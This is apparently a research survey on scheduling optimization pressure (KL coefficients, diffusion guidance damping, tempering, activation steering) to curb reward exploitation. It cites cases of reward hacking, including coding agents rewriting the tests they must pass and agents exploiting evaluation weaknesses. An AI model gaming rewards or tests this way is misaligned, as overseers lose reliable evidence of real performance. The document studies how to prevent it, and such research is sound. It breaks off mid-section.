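# Changing optimization pressure over time to limit reward exploitation

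## Optimization pressure, reward exploitation and the kinds of schedule

Developers often improve a generative AI model by pushing it toward outputs that earn a high score. The score may come from a model that predicts human preferences, an AI model that acts as a judge, or a suite of software tests. Each score only approximates what the developers want, and a model pushed hard enough tends to produce bad outputs that score well. Some remedies keep the same score but vary how hard the model is pushed over time, either while it generates an output, while it works through a task, or while it trains. Most direct tests of this idea use image generators. Far fewer use language models, or agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as a code interpreter.

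### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the measurable score. The true reward is what the designers want, which they can rarely compute at scale. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drafted clinical note. A physician's review is the true reward, but physicians are expensive, so developers train against an AI judge's grade.

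Reward exploitation means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not improve the true reward, or that reduce it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) lists reward hacking, reward gaming, specification gaming and reward overoptimization as synonyms or closely related terms. The survey's examples range from wordy answers, which evaluators tend to overrate, to coding agents that rewrite the tests their programs have to pass.

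Some definitions of reward exploitation require the true reward to fall. That is too narrow for practical purposes, because a score can also rise without any real improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that looked for defects, where a revised prompt raised the judge's pass rate for the written rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt only adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the precision of the defect-finding did not change.

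Exploitation is also different from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an overoptimized model gets better at the proxy, even on new examples, but this no longer makes it better at the goal. More training data of the same kind won't necessarily help.

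### Pressure, KL divergence and the tilted distribution

Optimization pressure is how strongly a procedure favors outputs with a high proxy reward over what the model would have produced anyway. "Anyway" refers to the base model, or reference model: the model before anyone applies the reward. (Lambert notes that this is most often a model that already follows instructions, though some recipes use an earlier checkpoint of the reward training itself.)

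To say how far optimization has moved a model, researchers use the KL divergence. If the base model produces output y with probability $p_0(y)$ and the optimized model produces it with probability $p(y)$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

The value is zero when the two models agree on every output, and it is large when the optimized model often produces outputs that the base model almost never produces.

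The usual training objective rewards a high proxy score and charges for divergence:

$$\max_p \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0).$$

Here r is the proxy reward and β is the KL coefficient, which sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the base model. A lower β means more optimization pressure. The penalty is used because designers often build or train a proxy on the base model's outputs, so its scores are most trustworthy near that model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives this rationale and notes that the penalty also limits how much the model can learn.

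This problem has an exact solution. Write λ for 1/β, and call it the reward strength. Dividing the objective by β and collecting terms turns it into $\log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$, where

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\;p_0(y)\,\exp\big(\lambda\, r(y)\big)$$

and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Since log Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, the best choice is p = p\*. This is the reward-tilted distribution: take the base model's probabilities, multiply each by exp(λ × reward), and rescale.

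At λ = 0, the tilted distribution is the same as the base model's. As λ grows without limit, the distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that the base model can produce. The limit to outputs the base model can produce excludes very little for a language model because, as Wahi points out, an ordinary model gives every permitted finite string some positive probability. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that, between these extremes, the tilted distributions give the highest proxy reward possible at their KL divergence from the base model. A procedure that varies the optimization pressure over time therefore can't get a higher proxy reward at the same divergence, though it could get a higher true reward.

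### A worked example

Suppose a model can give only three answers to some request. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Base probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 5 | −5 |

The proxy is right about the first two answers and badly wrong about a third that almost never appears. Applying the tilt at four strengths gives:

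| λ | P(ordinary) | P(good) | P(exploit) | Expected proxy | Expected true | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.649 | 0.320 | 0.031 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.411 | 0.083 | 1.24 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.191 | 0.777 | 4.27 | −3.51 | 5.19 |

Moderate optimization pressure improves the model, more than doubling the expected true reward by λ = 0.75. The true reward peaks near λ = 0.8 and then declines, and by about λ = 1.15 the optimized model is worse than the one it started from. The proxy reward rises throughout, so someone who watched only the proxy column would miss the decline.

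The arithmetic behind the reversal is short. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, writes out the relative probability of any two outputs a and b under the tilt:

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\;\exp\big(\lambda\,[r(a)-r(b)]\big).$$

In the base model, the good answer is 99 times as common as the exploit. But the exploit scores three points higher, so its probability relative to the good answer grows by a factor of exp(3λ), which is about 20 at λ = 1 and about 403 at λ = 2. The exploit overtakes the good answer at λ ≈ 1.53. Because this growth is exponential in the pressure λ, making the exploit rarer gives little protection. If it were ten times rarer, it would still overtake the good answer at about λ = 2.3.

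The KL penalty does not prevent the bad outcome either. At λ = 2 the coefficient β is 0.5, so a divergence of 5.19 subtracts about 2.6 points from the objective. The expected proxy rises by 4.07, so the objective still increases overall.

Spot checks would probably not have caught the problem in advance either, because a reviewer who read 100 random answers from the base model would miss the exploit about nine times in ten. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a very similar model, with one good output and a set of rare bad ones that the judge overrates. The judge looks well calibrated on samples from the base model, but the bad outputs still come to dominate under enough optimization pressure.

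The rise and fall in the example is a common pattern, often plotted as an overoptimization curve, but an imperfect proxy does not guarantee it. In Wahi's case, the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, so it still ranks every output correctly and no amount of optimization pressure does harm. Harm depends on whether the proxy's errors affect outputs that optimization makes more common.

The tilted distribution depends only on λ, the base model and the reward, not on the order in which someone applied the pressure. If real procedures reached it exactly, a schedule would just be an indirect way of choosing λ. In practice, training runs stop before they converge, and methods that steer a model during generation rely on approximations at each step. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that a standard approximation in image generation overshoots the tilt even in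 very simple mathematical settings. Any benefit from timing has to come from such departures from the tilt, or from deliberately aiming at something else.

### What "over time" can mean

Papers on changing pressure "over time" use at least three different clocks, and they often use the word "step" for all of them.

The shortest kind of schedule runs within a single output. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes a little at each denoising step until a picture remains. *Dual Orthogonal Guidance for Robust Diffusion-based Handwritten Text Generation* (2025) describes this process as coarse to fine, with noise dominating the first steps and later steps filling in detail. A language model instead computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), a sampler draws one, and the model repeats the calculation with that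 token added to the text.

In diffusion models, guidance applies pressure during generation by changing each denoising step to move the image toward a higher reward, without retraining. *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats a schedule as a list of guidance strengths, one per step. The nearest equivalent for language models is activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it generates text. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, vary both the strength of this addition and the number of tokens it lasts for.

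"Early" and "late" mean different things in diffusion models and standard language models, so a result about one is weak evidence about the other. A diffusion model reworks the entire picture at every step, so a late intervention can still change all of it. A standard language model never revises a token it has emitted, so a late intervention affects only what remains to be written. Steering experiments are also limited as evidence about reward exploitation, because a steering direction usually stands for a behavior, such as a tone or an answer format, and need not track any reward. They show how timing affects a model's behavior and general competence, but they bear on reward exploitation only by analogy, unless the direction happens to raise a flawed score.

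A schedule could also run on a longer timescale and vary the pressure across an agent's turns, so that the pressure in turn 30 differs from the pressure in turn 3. In one turn the agent writes some text, perhaps calls a tool, and receives the result. Each turn may contain many tokens. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) studies agents that run code, edit files, run tests and refine their work as they go, and that can earn a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation.

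The longest timescale for a schedule is measured in training updates. In each update, the training procedure scores a batch of outputs and adjusts the model's weights. *ReToolSQL* (2026) reports a schedule of this type for a model that learns to write database queries with the help of tools. β is 0.005 for the first 40 training steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero from then on. The schedule changes how strongly the weights move toward the reward from one update to the next. Although the trained system is an agent, β does not change between the turns of any one run.

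Standard reward training does not track what happens on the shorter timescales. Lambert explains that it usually treats a complete answer as a single action with a single reward, so the score does not show which part of the answer earned it. Training therefore cannot distinguish an exploit that begins in the opening sentence from one that begins in the final paragraph.

### Two meanings of annealing

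Many papers call a gradual reduction "annealing", but whether this raises or lowers optimization pressure depends on which quantity shrinks.

*KDRL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lowers the KL coefficient β linearly from 0.005 to 0.001, and training shifts from imitation toward reward. Annealing here increases the optimization pressure. The penalty measures distance from a stronger teacher model instead of the usual base model, but lowering β has an effect in the same direction.

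In steering and guidance, annealing lowers the optimization pressure. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reduces the steering coefficient as the text proceeds, after finding that a large constant value made a small language model repeat the word "Since" over and over. *Dimension-Free Multimodal Sampling via Preconditioned Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (2026) describes annealed guidance for diffusion models as starting with a large guidance scale and reducing it near the end. Pooling these results with work in which annealing raises the pressure, as evidence that "annealing helps", would combine support for opposite policies.

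The symbols are also easy to misread. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' paper and in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, β is the strength of the tilt, written λ above, so a higher β there means more pressure.

### Five positions

A schedule, strictly speaking, fixes the optimization pressure for each step in advance, while an adaptive rule sets it from something measured during the run. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) uses an adaptive rule in training. The rule multiplies β by 1.5 when the measured KL divergence is more than 20% above a target, divides β by 1.5 when the divergence is more than 20% below it, and keeps β between a floor and a ceiling.

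Views on what either kind of rule achieves fall into five positions, some of which a person could hold together.

- Weak early and strong late: pressure should stay low while the output is still mostly noise and its final reward is hard to predict, and reach full strength near the end, as Dandapanthula and Boffi propose for diffusion models.
- Strong early and then none: a short push at the start can set the course of a text and leave the model's abilities undisturbed for the rest of it, as Zhu and Zhu suggest for steering.
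- Only the total matters: exploitation depends on how much pressure a model has undergone overall, so a lower constant setting or an earlier stop does as well as any schedule.
- Adjust to measurements: the right pressure varies from run to run, so a rule should set it from what it observes and not from a timetable.
- No schedule repairs a wrong reward: timing cannot teach a model to prefer an honest answer to an exploit with the same score, since, as *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves for the exact solution above, two outputs with equal reward keep their base-model ratio at every value of β.

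## The case for weak guidance early and strong guidance late in diffusion models

Reward models score finished images, so guiding a diffusion model partway through sampling requires predicting the final image and scoring that prediction. Early in sampling the prediction is poor, which is the main reason to keep guidance weak at first and bring it to full strength near the end.

A simple case shows how poor the guess is. Let time t run from 0, pure noise, to 1, the finished output, and let the state in between be a blend of the two:

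$$X_t = (1-t)\,X_0 + t\,X_1.$$

Here $X_0$ is noise with variance 1 and $X_1$ is the output. Suppose the outputs follow a bell curve with variance σ². Someone who knows the state at time t is still uncertain about the output, and the variance that remains is

$$\sigma^2_{1|t} = \frac{\sigma^2(1-t)^2}{(1-t)^2+t^2\sigma^2}.$$

With σ = 1, this is 0.99 at t = 0.1, 0.50 at t = 0.5 and 0.012 at t = 0.9. Knowing the state a tenth of the way through the run therefore reduces the uncertainty about the result by about one percent.

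### Exact guidance and the estimate used in practice

Uncertainty alone does not call for a schedule. An ideal method would consider every way the picture might turn out and push by the right amount at each step. Dandapanthula and Boffi start from that ideal. Exact guidance relies on a quantity called the Doob h-function:

$$h_t(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\lambda\, r(X_1)) \,\big|\, X_t = x\big].$$

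To compute h for a state x, one would let the base model finish the image from x many times at random and average exp(λ × reward) over the finished images. Exact guidance adds a push in the direction that increases log h fastest. If the base process is random enough that the finished image does not depend on the starting noise, the guided outputs follow the reward-tilted distribution exactly.

Nobody can compute that average for a real image model, because it would take a huge number of endings at every step. Practitioners draw k endings and use

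$$\hat h_t(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \exp\big(\lambda\, r(X_1^{(i)})\big).$$

Dandapanthula and Boffi usually keep k, the number of endings per guided step, small because larger values take longer to run. On their hardware, one image took 7 to 15 seconds without guidance, 11 to 23 seconds with one ending per guided step, and 37 to 76 seconds with eight.

The estimate of h is right on average, but guidance uses its logarithm, which is generally wrong on average. When h is estimated from a single ending, the logarithm cancels the exponential, so the push averages λ times the plain average of the reward's slope over all endings. Exact guidance instead weights each ending's slope in proportion to exp(λ × reward). If the reward has a single smooth peak, the endings with the most weight are already close to the peak and need little correction. The plain average gives full weight to poor endings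 that exact guidance would nearly ignore, so it pushes too hard.

The excess is largest early in the run, when the possible endings differ most. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that taking smaller steps, with a fresh ending at each one, does not help because it averages out the random error but leaves the bias.

### How far one-sample guidance overshoots

They work out the size of the bias for outputs that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and a reward of −(x − a)², which is highest at a. The answer depends only on x = λσ². The tilted distribution has its mean a fraction 2x/(1 + 2x) of the way from μ to a, and its variance is σ²/(1 + 2x). One-sample guidance gives

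$$\text{fraction} = \sqrt{\pi x}\;e^{-x}\,\mathrm{erfi}(\sqrt{x}), \qquad \text{variance} = \sigma^2 e^{-2x},$$

where erfi is the imaginary error function, a standard function that grows very quickly.

For σ² = 1 and λ = 2, exact guidance moves the mean 0.80 of the way to the reward's maximum and leaves a variance of 0.20. One-sample guidance moves the mean 1.28 times the distance to the maximum, overshooting it, and leaves a variance of 0.018. This is less than a tenth of the correct variance, and the fraction falls as λ grows because the one-sample variance shrinks exponentially while the exact variance shrinks only like 1/λ.

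Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, but in this example it does not always earn more reward. If a lies three standard deviations from μ, the expected reward is about −0.56 under the exact tilt and −0.72 under one-sample guidance, because one-sample guidance overshoots the mean by more than its smaller variance makes up for. The calculation measures departure from the tilted distribution and does not include a separate true reward.

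Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that drawing more endings, an obvious repair, has a limited effect: the outputs with k endings can differ from the outputs with one ending by at most a constant times √(log k). This limit grows so slowly that doubling its value at k = 8 would take 4,096 endings. In their simulation of this Gaussian case, raising k made no visible difference.

Another possible repair, keeping one ending and lowering λ, fails because no single value of λ corrects two errors of different sizes. The table applies the formulas above to the same example, where the target is the tilt at λ = 2.

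| Method | Fraction of the way to the maximum | Variance left |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0 | 1 |
| Exact guidance, λ = 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| One sample, λ = 2 | 1.28 | 0.018 |
| One sample, constant λ = 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| One sample, constant λ = 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| One sample, damped schedule | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A constant of 0.80 gives the right variance and the wrong mean. A constant of 0.58 gives the right mean and the wrong variance.

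### The damping schedule

The last row uses the schedule that Dandapanthula and Boffi call reward damping:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda\,\sigma^2_{1|t}}.$$

The formula comes from comparing exact guidance with one-sample guidance. In the Gaussian case, the exact push equals the one-sample push divided by 1 + 2λσ²₁|ₜ, so dividing λ by the same factor removes the bias. For σ = 1 and λ = 2, the guidance strength is 0.40 at the start, 0.67 halfway, 1.91 at t = 0.9 and 2 at the end. The schedule adds negligible computation.

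The schedule also limits how strong early guidance should be. At t = 0 the strength is λ/(1 + 2λσ²), which stays below 1/(2σ²) however large the final strength λ becomes. With σ = 1, the starting strength should be 0.40 for a final strength of 2 and just under 0.50 for a final strength of 200, so nearly all the extra pressure belongs late in the run.

This is the best argument for any schedule in the literature on image generation, because the rising shape follows from a proof and the best constant provably fails. But the proof covers only a quadratic reward and a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. For real models nobody knows σ, and Dandapanthula and Boffi treat it as a setting to tune. Their simulations suggest that the method still helps, though less, outside the case the proof covers. Damping restored a sensible spread for mixtures of two normal distributions,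 including those with unequal weights or off-center positions, but it only partly corrected the bias for a reward with two peaks.

Damping is also meant only to make the sampler match the tilted distribution. In the earlier three-answer example, a perfectly damped sampler at λ = 2 would still choose the exploit 78% of the time. The schedule prevents harm from overshooting the chosen λ, but it doesn't help when that λ is too high for a flawed reward.

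### Tests on a large image model

Dandapanthula and Boffi tried the schedule on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. Some of the rewards were deliberately crude, such as one that measured how blue the image was. For a prompt with an artist and candles, ordinary guidance produced a flat blue image with neither, while damped guidance produced a very blue image that still showed both. Another reward measured how bright a circle at the top right was relative to the rest of the image. Ordinary guidance brightened the circle by removing a welder, but damped guidance kept the welder.

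They also used ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. One prompt was for a miner in a diorama split between scenes above and below ground. Ordinary guidance produced dramatic images that lacked the split, while damped guidance produced images that included it.

These are clear cases of exploitation, since the score rose while things the prompt asked for disappeared. But they are only example images, four per condition for a handful of prompts, and nobody counted how often either method failed.

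The settings also make the damped and ordinary runs hard to compare. The damped runs all used λ = 100, with σ between 0.05 and 0.15, while ordinary runs used a constant 50 for some prompts and 100 for others. For a prompt about an outdoor market, ordinary guidance ran at 50, while the formula gives the damped run (σ = 0.05) a strength of about 67 at the start, rising to 100. The damped run was therefore stronger throughout, so weak early pressure cannot be the reason its picture looked better. For the artist and candles, the formula gives about 33 for the first half of the run, against a constant 50, so that comparison does involve weaker early guidance. Guidance acted on only five of the 28 denoising steps.

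Dandapanthula and Boffi give numbers for one experiment, in which the prompt described a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER". The reward came from a vision-language model asked whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. Across 20 images per condition, the average probability of a "yes" was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with ordinary guidance and 0.83 with damping. Ordinary guidance lowered the score it was supposed to raise, so this is a failure to optimize, not exploitation. Damping did better than ordinary guidance, but its lead over no guidance is within the margin of error (±0.07 for the unguided images).

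### Why guidance cannot reach a distant mode

In the same experiment, generating 16 images and keeping the best one brought every method, including the one with no guidance, to between 0.90 and 0.91. Dandapanthula and Boffi explain this in terms of modes. A mode is a cluster of similar outputs, separated from other clusters by outputs the model rarely produces. Pictures with a legible sign and pictures with a garbled one might be two such clusters.

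Exact guidance can pull a state toward a distant mode. The h-function averages over all endings, and a distant ending with a very high reward can dominate that average even if unlikely. A method that samples one or eight endings will almost never sample that one, because nearly all endings sampled from a given state land in the mode the state is already heading toward.

In an extreme case, guidance has no effect. Suppose half the base model's outputs fall in a cluster on the left and half in one on the right, with a reward of −R on the left and 0 on the right. The tilted distribution puts a share 1/(1 + e^(−λR)) of outputs on the right, which approaches one as R grows. But the reward is flat within each cluster, so its gradient there is zero. Guidance computed from any finite number of endings per step is therefore also zero, and half the outputs still land on the left.

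Best-of-n does not need a slope. It fails only if all n outputs land on the left, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−n). In simulation, the success rates were 0.740, 0.931 and 0.996 for n = 2, 4 and 8, close to the predicted 0.750, 0.938 and 0.996.

No schedule helps where the reward is flat, because zero guidance multiplied by any λ is still zero. Even where the reward has a slope, damping weakens guidance while the output could still go to either mode. A weak start is therefore a drawback if the reward is meant to influence what the picture contains as well as how it looks.

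Best-of-n on unguided outputs can be seen as the extreme version of weak early and strong late guidance, since it applies all the pressure to finished images, where the reward can be computed directly rather than estimated. In the diner test this did about as well as best-of-n with damped guidance (0.904 against 0.914 at n = 16), but it required generating 16 images for each one kept. It doesn't protect against a flawed reward, because it selects whichever mode the proxy scores highest. Raising n also increases the pressure, which can exceed the intended tilt. If λR = 1 in the example above, the tilt puts 73% of outputs on the right, while best-of-4 puts 94% there.

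### Annealed Importance Guidance

Two years before the damping schedule, a group at NVIDIA and the University of Pennsylvania had arrived at a similar shape from a different worry. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, were concerned that models trained on a reward end up drawing nearly the same picture every time. They first trained a model with DRaFT, a method that computes how each weight affects the reward of the final image and adjusts the weights accordingly. Then, when generating images, they blended the trained model with the base model:

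$$s_t(x) = g(t)\,s^{\text{base}}_t(x) + \big(1-g(t)\big)\,s^{\text{trained}}_t(x).$$

Each s is the denoising direction that one of the models predicts, and g falls steadily from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1, so control shifts from the base model to the reward-trained model over the run. Jena and colleagues named this method Annealed Importance Guidance.

They reason that early steps settle which mode the picture belongs to. For example, if two clusters are centered at −1 and +1, the blend of noise and output used above puts their centers 2t apart at time t, with noise of standard deviation 1 − t. At t = 0.1 the centers are 0.2 apart under noise of 0.9, so the clusters are indistinguishable and a run could still end in either. By t = 0.9 they are 1.8 apart under noise of 0.1, and the run's cluster is settled. Leaving the early steps to the base model preserves its variety, and the trained model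 then moves each picture to the nearest high-reward version of itself.

Unlike the FLUX.1 examples, this study compared the schedule with a range of constant settings. One alternative was a KL penalty during training, tested with eight coefficients from 0.1 to 50, each of which required a separate four-hour training run on eight H100 processors. The other was LoRA scaling. DRaFT trains a separate, compact change to the weights (a LoRA), and LoRA scaling multiplies that change by a constant between 0 and 1, so the entire sampling run uses a model partway between the base and trained versions.

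Jena and colleagues plotted reward against diversity for two versions of Stable Diffusion and two preference models, PickScore and HPSv2. They measured diversity by generating 50 images for each of 40 prompts and comparing them with the base model's images. For models trained on PickScore, the schedule had a better tradeoff curve than either alternative, although LoRA scaling was competitive on one of the diversity measures. The advantage was smaller for models trained on HPSv2.

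This is good evidence that timing matters for diversity, though the comparison with the KL penalty may be less fair. Training computed gradients for both the reward and the penalty through the last denoising step only, so the penalty had little direct influence on the early steps that determine which mode an image belongs to. A KL penalty that acted on every denoising step might have done better. LoRA scaling does act on every step, so it is the fairer constant baseline.

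In a user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes comparing the scheduled images with images from DRaFT without any regularization. Across the four combinations of model and reward, they judged the scheduled images more diverse in 77% to 87% of votes and better in quality in 32% to 58%. The remaining votes were ties or favored DRaFT. The votes therefore show that people like the scheduled images better than those of an unregularized model, but the study did not compare a schedule with a well-chosen constant.

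### Lost diversity and exploitation

Jena and colleagues mostly measured lost diversity, which is a different problem from exploitation. They prove that a model trained only to maximize expected reward ends up producing only the highest-scoring image for each prompt, and they call this reward hacking. But the proof holds for any reward, including a perfect one, so a model can lose diversity without exploiting a flaw in the reward. A model could also exploit a flawed reward while still producing varied images.

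Their CLIP scores come closer to measuring exploitation. CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches its prompt. The DRaFT models consistently scored below the base model on CLIP, although they had been trained to score well on a preference model. Annealed Importance Guidance had higher CLIP scores than LoRA scaling on most sets of prompts. It did slightly worse on prompts for photographs, because the reward-trained models made everything look cartoonish and the schedule preserved more of that style. CLIP is not an independent measure here, because PickScore and HPSv2 are both modified versions of it.

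Jena and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes every mode of the base model has a high-reward region nearby, a limit that matches the analysis of distant modes. The assumption usually holds for style but often fails when the reward depends on the number or position of objects. By the time the trained model takes over, the layout is largely fixed. They report large gains in image quality but no significant gain in how well the images follow the prompt.

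They do not extend the argument to language models. They consider a constant penalty reasonable there because every token is part of the answer, whereas only the last state of a diffusion run is a picture.

### Raising the reward gradually while sampling

A more elaborate method works on several partly denoised images at once. *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) describes a version called Diffusion Alignment as Sampling. At each step, the method denoises every candidate with some guidance and weights each according to its predicted reward and its plausibility under the base model. It then copies candidates with high weights and drops those with low ones. It belongs to a family of statistical methods called sequential Monte Carlo.

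The schedule determines how much the predicted reward counts at each step. Candidates at time t should follow the distribution

$$\pi_t(x) \propto p_t(x)\,\exp\big(c_t\,\lambda\,\hat r(x)\big),$$

where $p_t$ is the base model's distribution of half-made pictures and $\hat r(x)$ is the reward of the model's best guess at the finished picture. The factor $c_t$ rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Researchers call this tempering. Kim and colleagues found that a simple rule fixed in advance worked well: after n steps the factor is (1 + γ)ⁿ − 1. With γ = 0.01, for instance, the reward would reach full weight after about 70 steps. (*VGAS* (2026), by contrast, sets a similar quantity from the measured spread of the rewards, which changed by a factor of 3.7 to 27.7 over a run.)

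The schedule starts at zero, again because the early guess is crude. If the reward counted fully from the first step, the few candidates whose early previews happened to score well would crowd out the others, and the run could not recover the dropped candidates. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) describes the same weakness in sequential Monte Carlo generally, where repeated selection based on inaccurate estimates can reduce diversity.

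Kim and colleagues prove that the method converges to the tilted distribution as the number of candidates grows. They also derive an upper bound on the error with many candidates and show that tempering never increases this bound. Tempering therefore makes the sampler more efficient without changing the distribution it converges to. Like reward damping, it does not correct a reward that is badly wrong at the chosen λ.

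Their experiments provide better evidence about exploitation than those on Annealed Importance Guidance, because they scored the images with preference models not used in the optimization. If a method raises its target score while scores from other models fall, it has probably exploited the target. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with an aesthetic score or PickScore as the target, the method reached rewards similar to or higher than those of models fine-tuned on the same target, while preserving HPSv2 and ImageReward scores and keeping more diversity. In a harder test with a limited number of reward evaluations, it improved both target and unseen rewards by up to 20% over the base model, whereas existing methods lowered the unseen rewards. These comparisons test the whole sampler, including its multiple candidates and repeated selection, so they don't isolate the effect of the rising schedule.

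A gradual schedule also doesn't help if none of the candidates starts from noise that can satisfy the reward. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) considers rewards that only a tiny fraction ε of starting noises can satisfy, such as a layout with a person on top of a car. If the reward gap is large enough, the KL divergence between the ideal starting noises and random ones is at least of order log(1/ε). The number of candidates a sampler needs can grow exponentially with that divergence, and therefore as a power of 1/ε. Smoothing the target over time does not remove the problem. In the paper's toy example, the tempered sampler left many candidates in poor regions.

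Their remedy is almost the opposite of a weak start, because it applies the reward to the initial noise, before denoising begins. It searches for promising starting points with several parallel chains. Chains with a weakened reward explore widely, and the starting points they reach are passed to a chain with the full reward. On tasks that specify the layout or the number of objects, this method outperformed Diffusion Alignment as Sampling, especially for complex prompts.

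Oh and colleagues observe that newer diffusion models that need only a few steps follow straighter paths from noise to image, and their early previews of the result are more reliable. This weakens the general case for waiting to apply strong guidance. The right amount of early guidance therefore depends on the model, and a schedule tuned on a model that needs many steps could apply too little early guidance to one that needs only a few.

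### Rewards that change with the stage of generation

All the methods so far have the reward at full strength by the end of the run. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) disagree that it should be. Their training method, Stage-Guided Per-step Optimization (SGPO), divides the run into three stages and trains each on a different objective, whereas standard reward training for diffusion models gives every denoising step the same credit for the final score.

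The pressure toward the preference score is strong in the middle stage and absent in the early and late stages. In the early stage, the reward is for moving away from the initial noise. In the middle stage, the reward is the preference score plus a bonus for changing the predicted picture in ways that improve its match to the prompt. In the late stage, a penalty applies if the result is far from what the base model would have produced. The boundaries between stages depend on the measured noise level and on how quickly the predicted picture's match to the prompt is changing.

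Yan and colleagues prove that the variance of the predicted output falls throughout the run, which is also the basis for reward damping. But they draw a different conclusion about the end of the run, arguing that once a picture's structure is fixed, the only way left to raise the score is to exaggerate small details. Dandapanthula and Boffi would apply full pressure at that point because the score no longer involves guesswork. The two positions are compatible because the right amount of late pressure depends on whether the reward can be trusted. Full pressure is correct for someone who trusts it and wants to sample its tilted distribution accurately. Someone who suspects that the reward is wrong about fine detail has a reason to ease off, and proofs about the tilt don't show whether that suspicion is right.

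To test for exploitation, Yan and colleagues trained each method until its aesthetic score was close to 6.0, then compared the images on scores not used in training. This is better than comparing methods after equal training time, which could favor a method that exploits the reward less only because it learns more slowly. The table shows some of the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5. DDPO is the standard method, B2DiffusionRL is another recent one, and SGPO here means DDPO with the staged rewards. LPIPS measures how much the images differ from one another.

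| Model | Aesthetic score (target) | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.514 | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.280 | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 0.266 | 0.601 |
| B2DiffusionRL | 6.029 | 21.09 | 0.965 | 0.279 | 0.647 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.278 | 0.653 |

DDPO raised the aesthetic score, but the other three preference scores fell below the base model's, as one would expect from exploitation. With SGPO's staged rewards, two of those three scores rose and the third barely changed. The match is approximate because SGPO stopped at an aesthetic score 0.04 below DDPO's, but that difference is unlikely to explain the gap in the other three scores.

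The other preference scores only approximate the true reward, and they may have the same errors as the target. According to Jena and colleagues, preference models of this kind match human choices at most 65% to 70% of the time. Yan and colleagues also ran a user study, in which people usually preferred SGPO's images to those from the original models and from conventionally trained versions.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from timing, because SGPO adds new rewards as well as rescheduling the old one. In a separate experiment with PickScore as the target, Yan and colleagues removed stages one at a time and also tried a version with a fixed exploration bonus throughout the run. This unstaged version achieved about three quarters of SGPO's gain in aesthetic score over the baseline (5.674, against 5.310 for the baseline and 5.808 for the full method), but only about a third of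 the gain on one measure of diversity. The match between image and prompt, measured by CLIP score, improved most in the versions that included the late pull toward the base model. The score was 0.239 with the middle stage alone and 0.244 with the middle and late stages together. This gives some support to easing off at the end, although it could also mean that a pull toward the base model helps at any stage.

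Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the protection has limits. SGPO's other scores held up well while the aesthetic score stayed below about 7, but they began to slip late in optimization, though less than under the competing methods. They attribute this decline to overoptimization, which they regard as inevitable.

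## The case for steering a language model only at the start of its output

Because a language model cannot revise its opening, the first few tokens can determine much of what follows. If its reply to a dangerous request opens with "Sorry", a refusal will almost always follow. This suggests steering strongly during the first few tokens and then stopping, the reverse of the schedule for images. On this view, steering the whole output adds little control and continues to damage the model's fluency and reasoning.

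### How an early push carries forward

Inside a language model, each token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the model's layers update in turn. Activation steering changes these numbers at one layer by adding a direction v:

$$h_t \;\to\; h_t + c_t\,v.$$

Here t is the token index, not the diffusion time used above, and $c_t$ is the strength of the push at token t. Researchers usually find v by running the model on examples with and without some behavior, averaging the activations in each group, and subtracting one average from the other. Zhu and Zhu used 100 examples of each kind for traits such as politeness.

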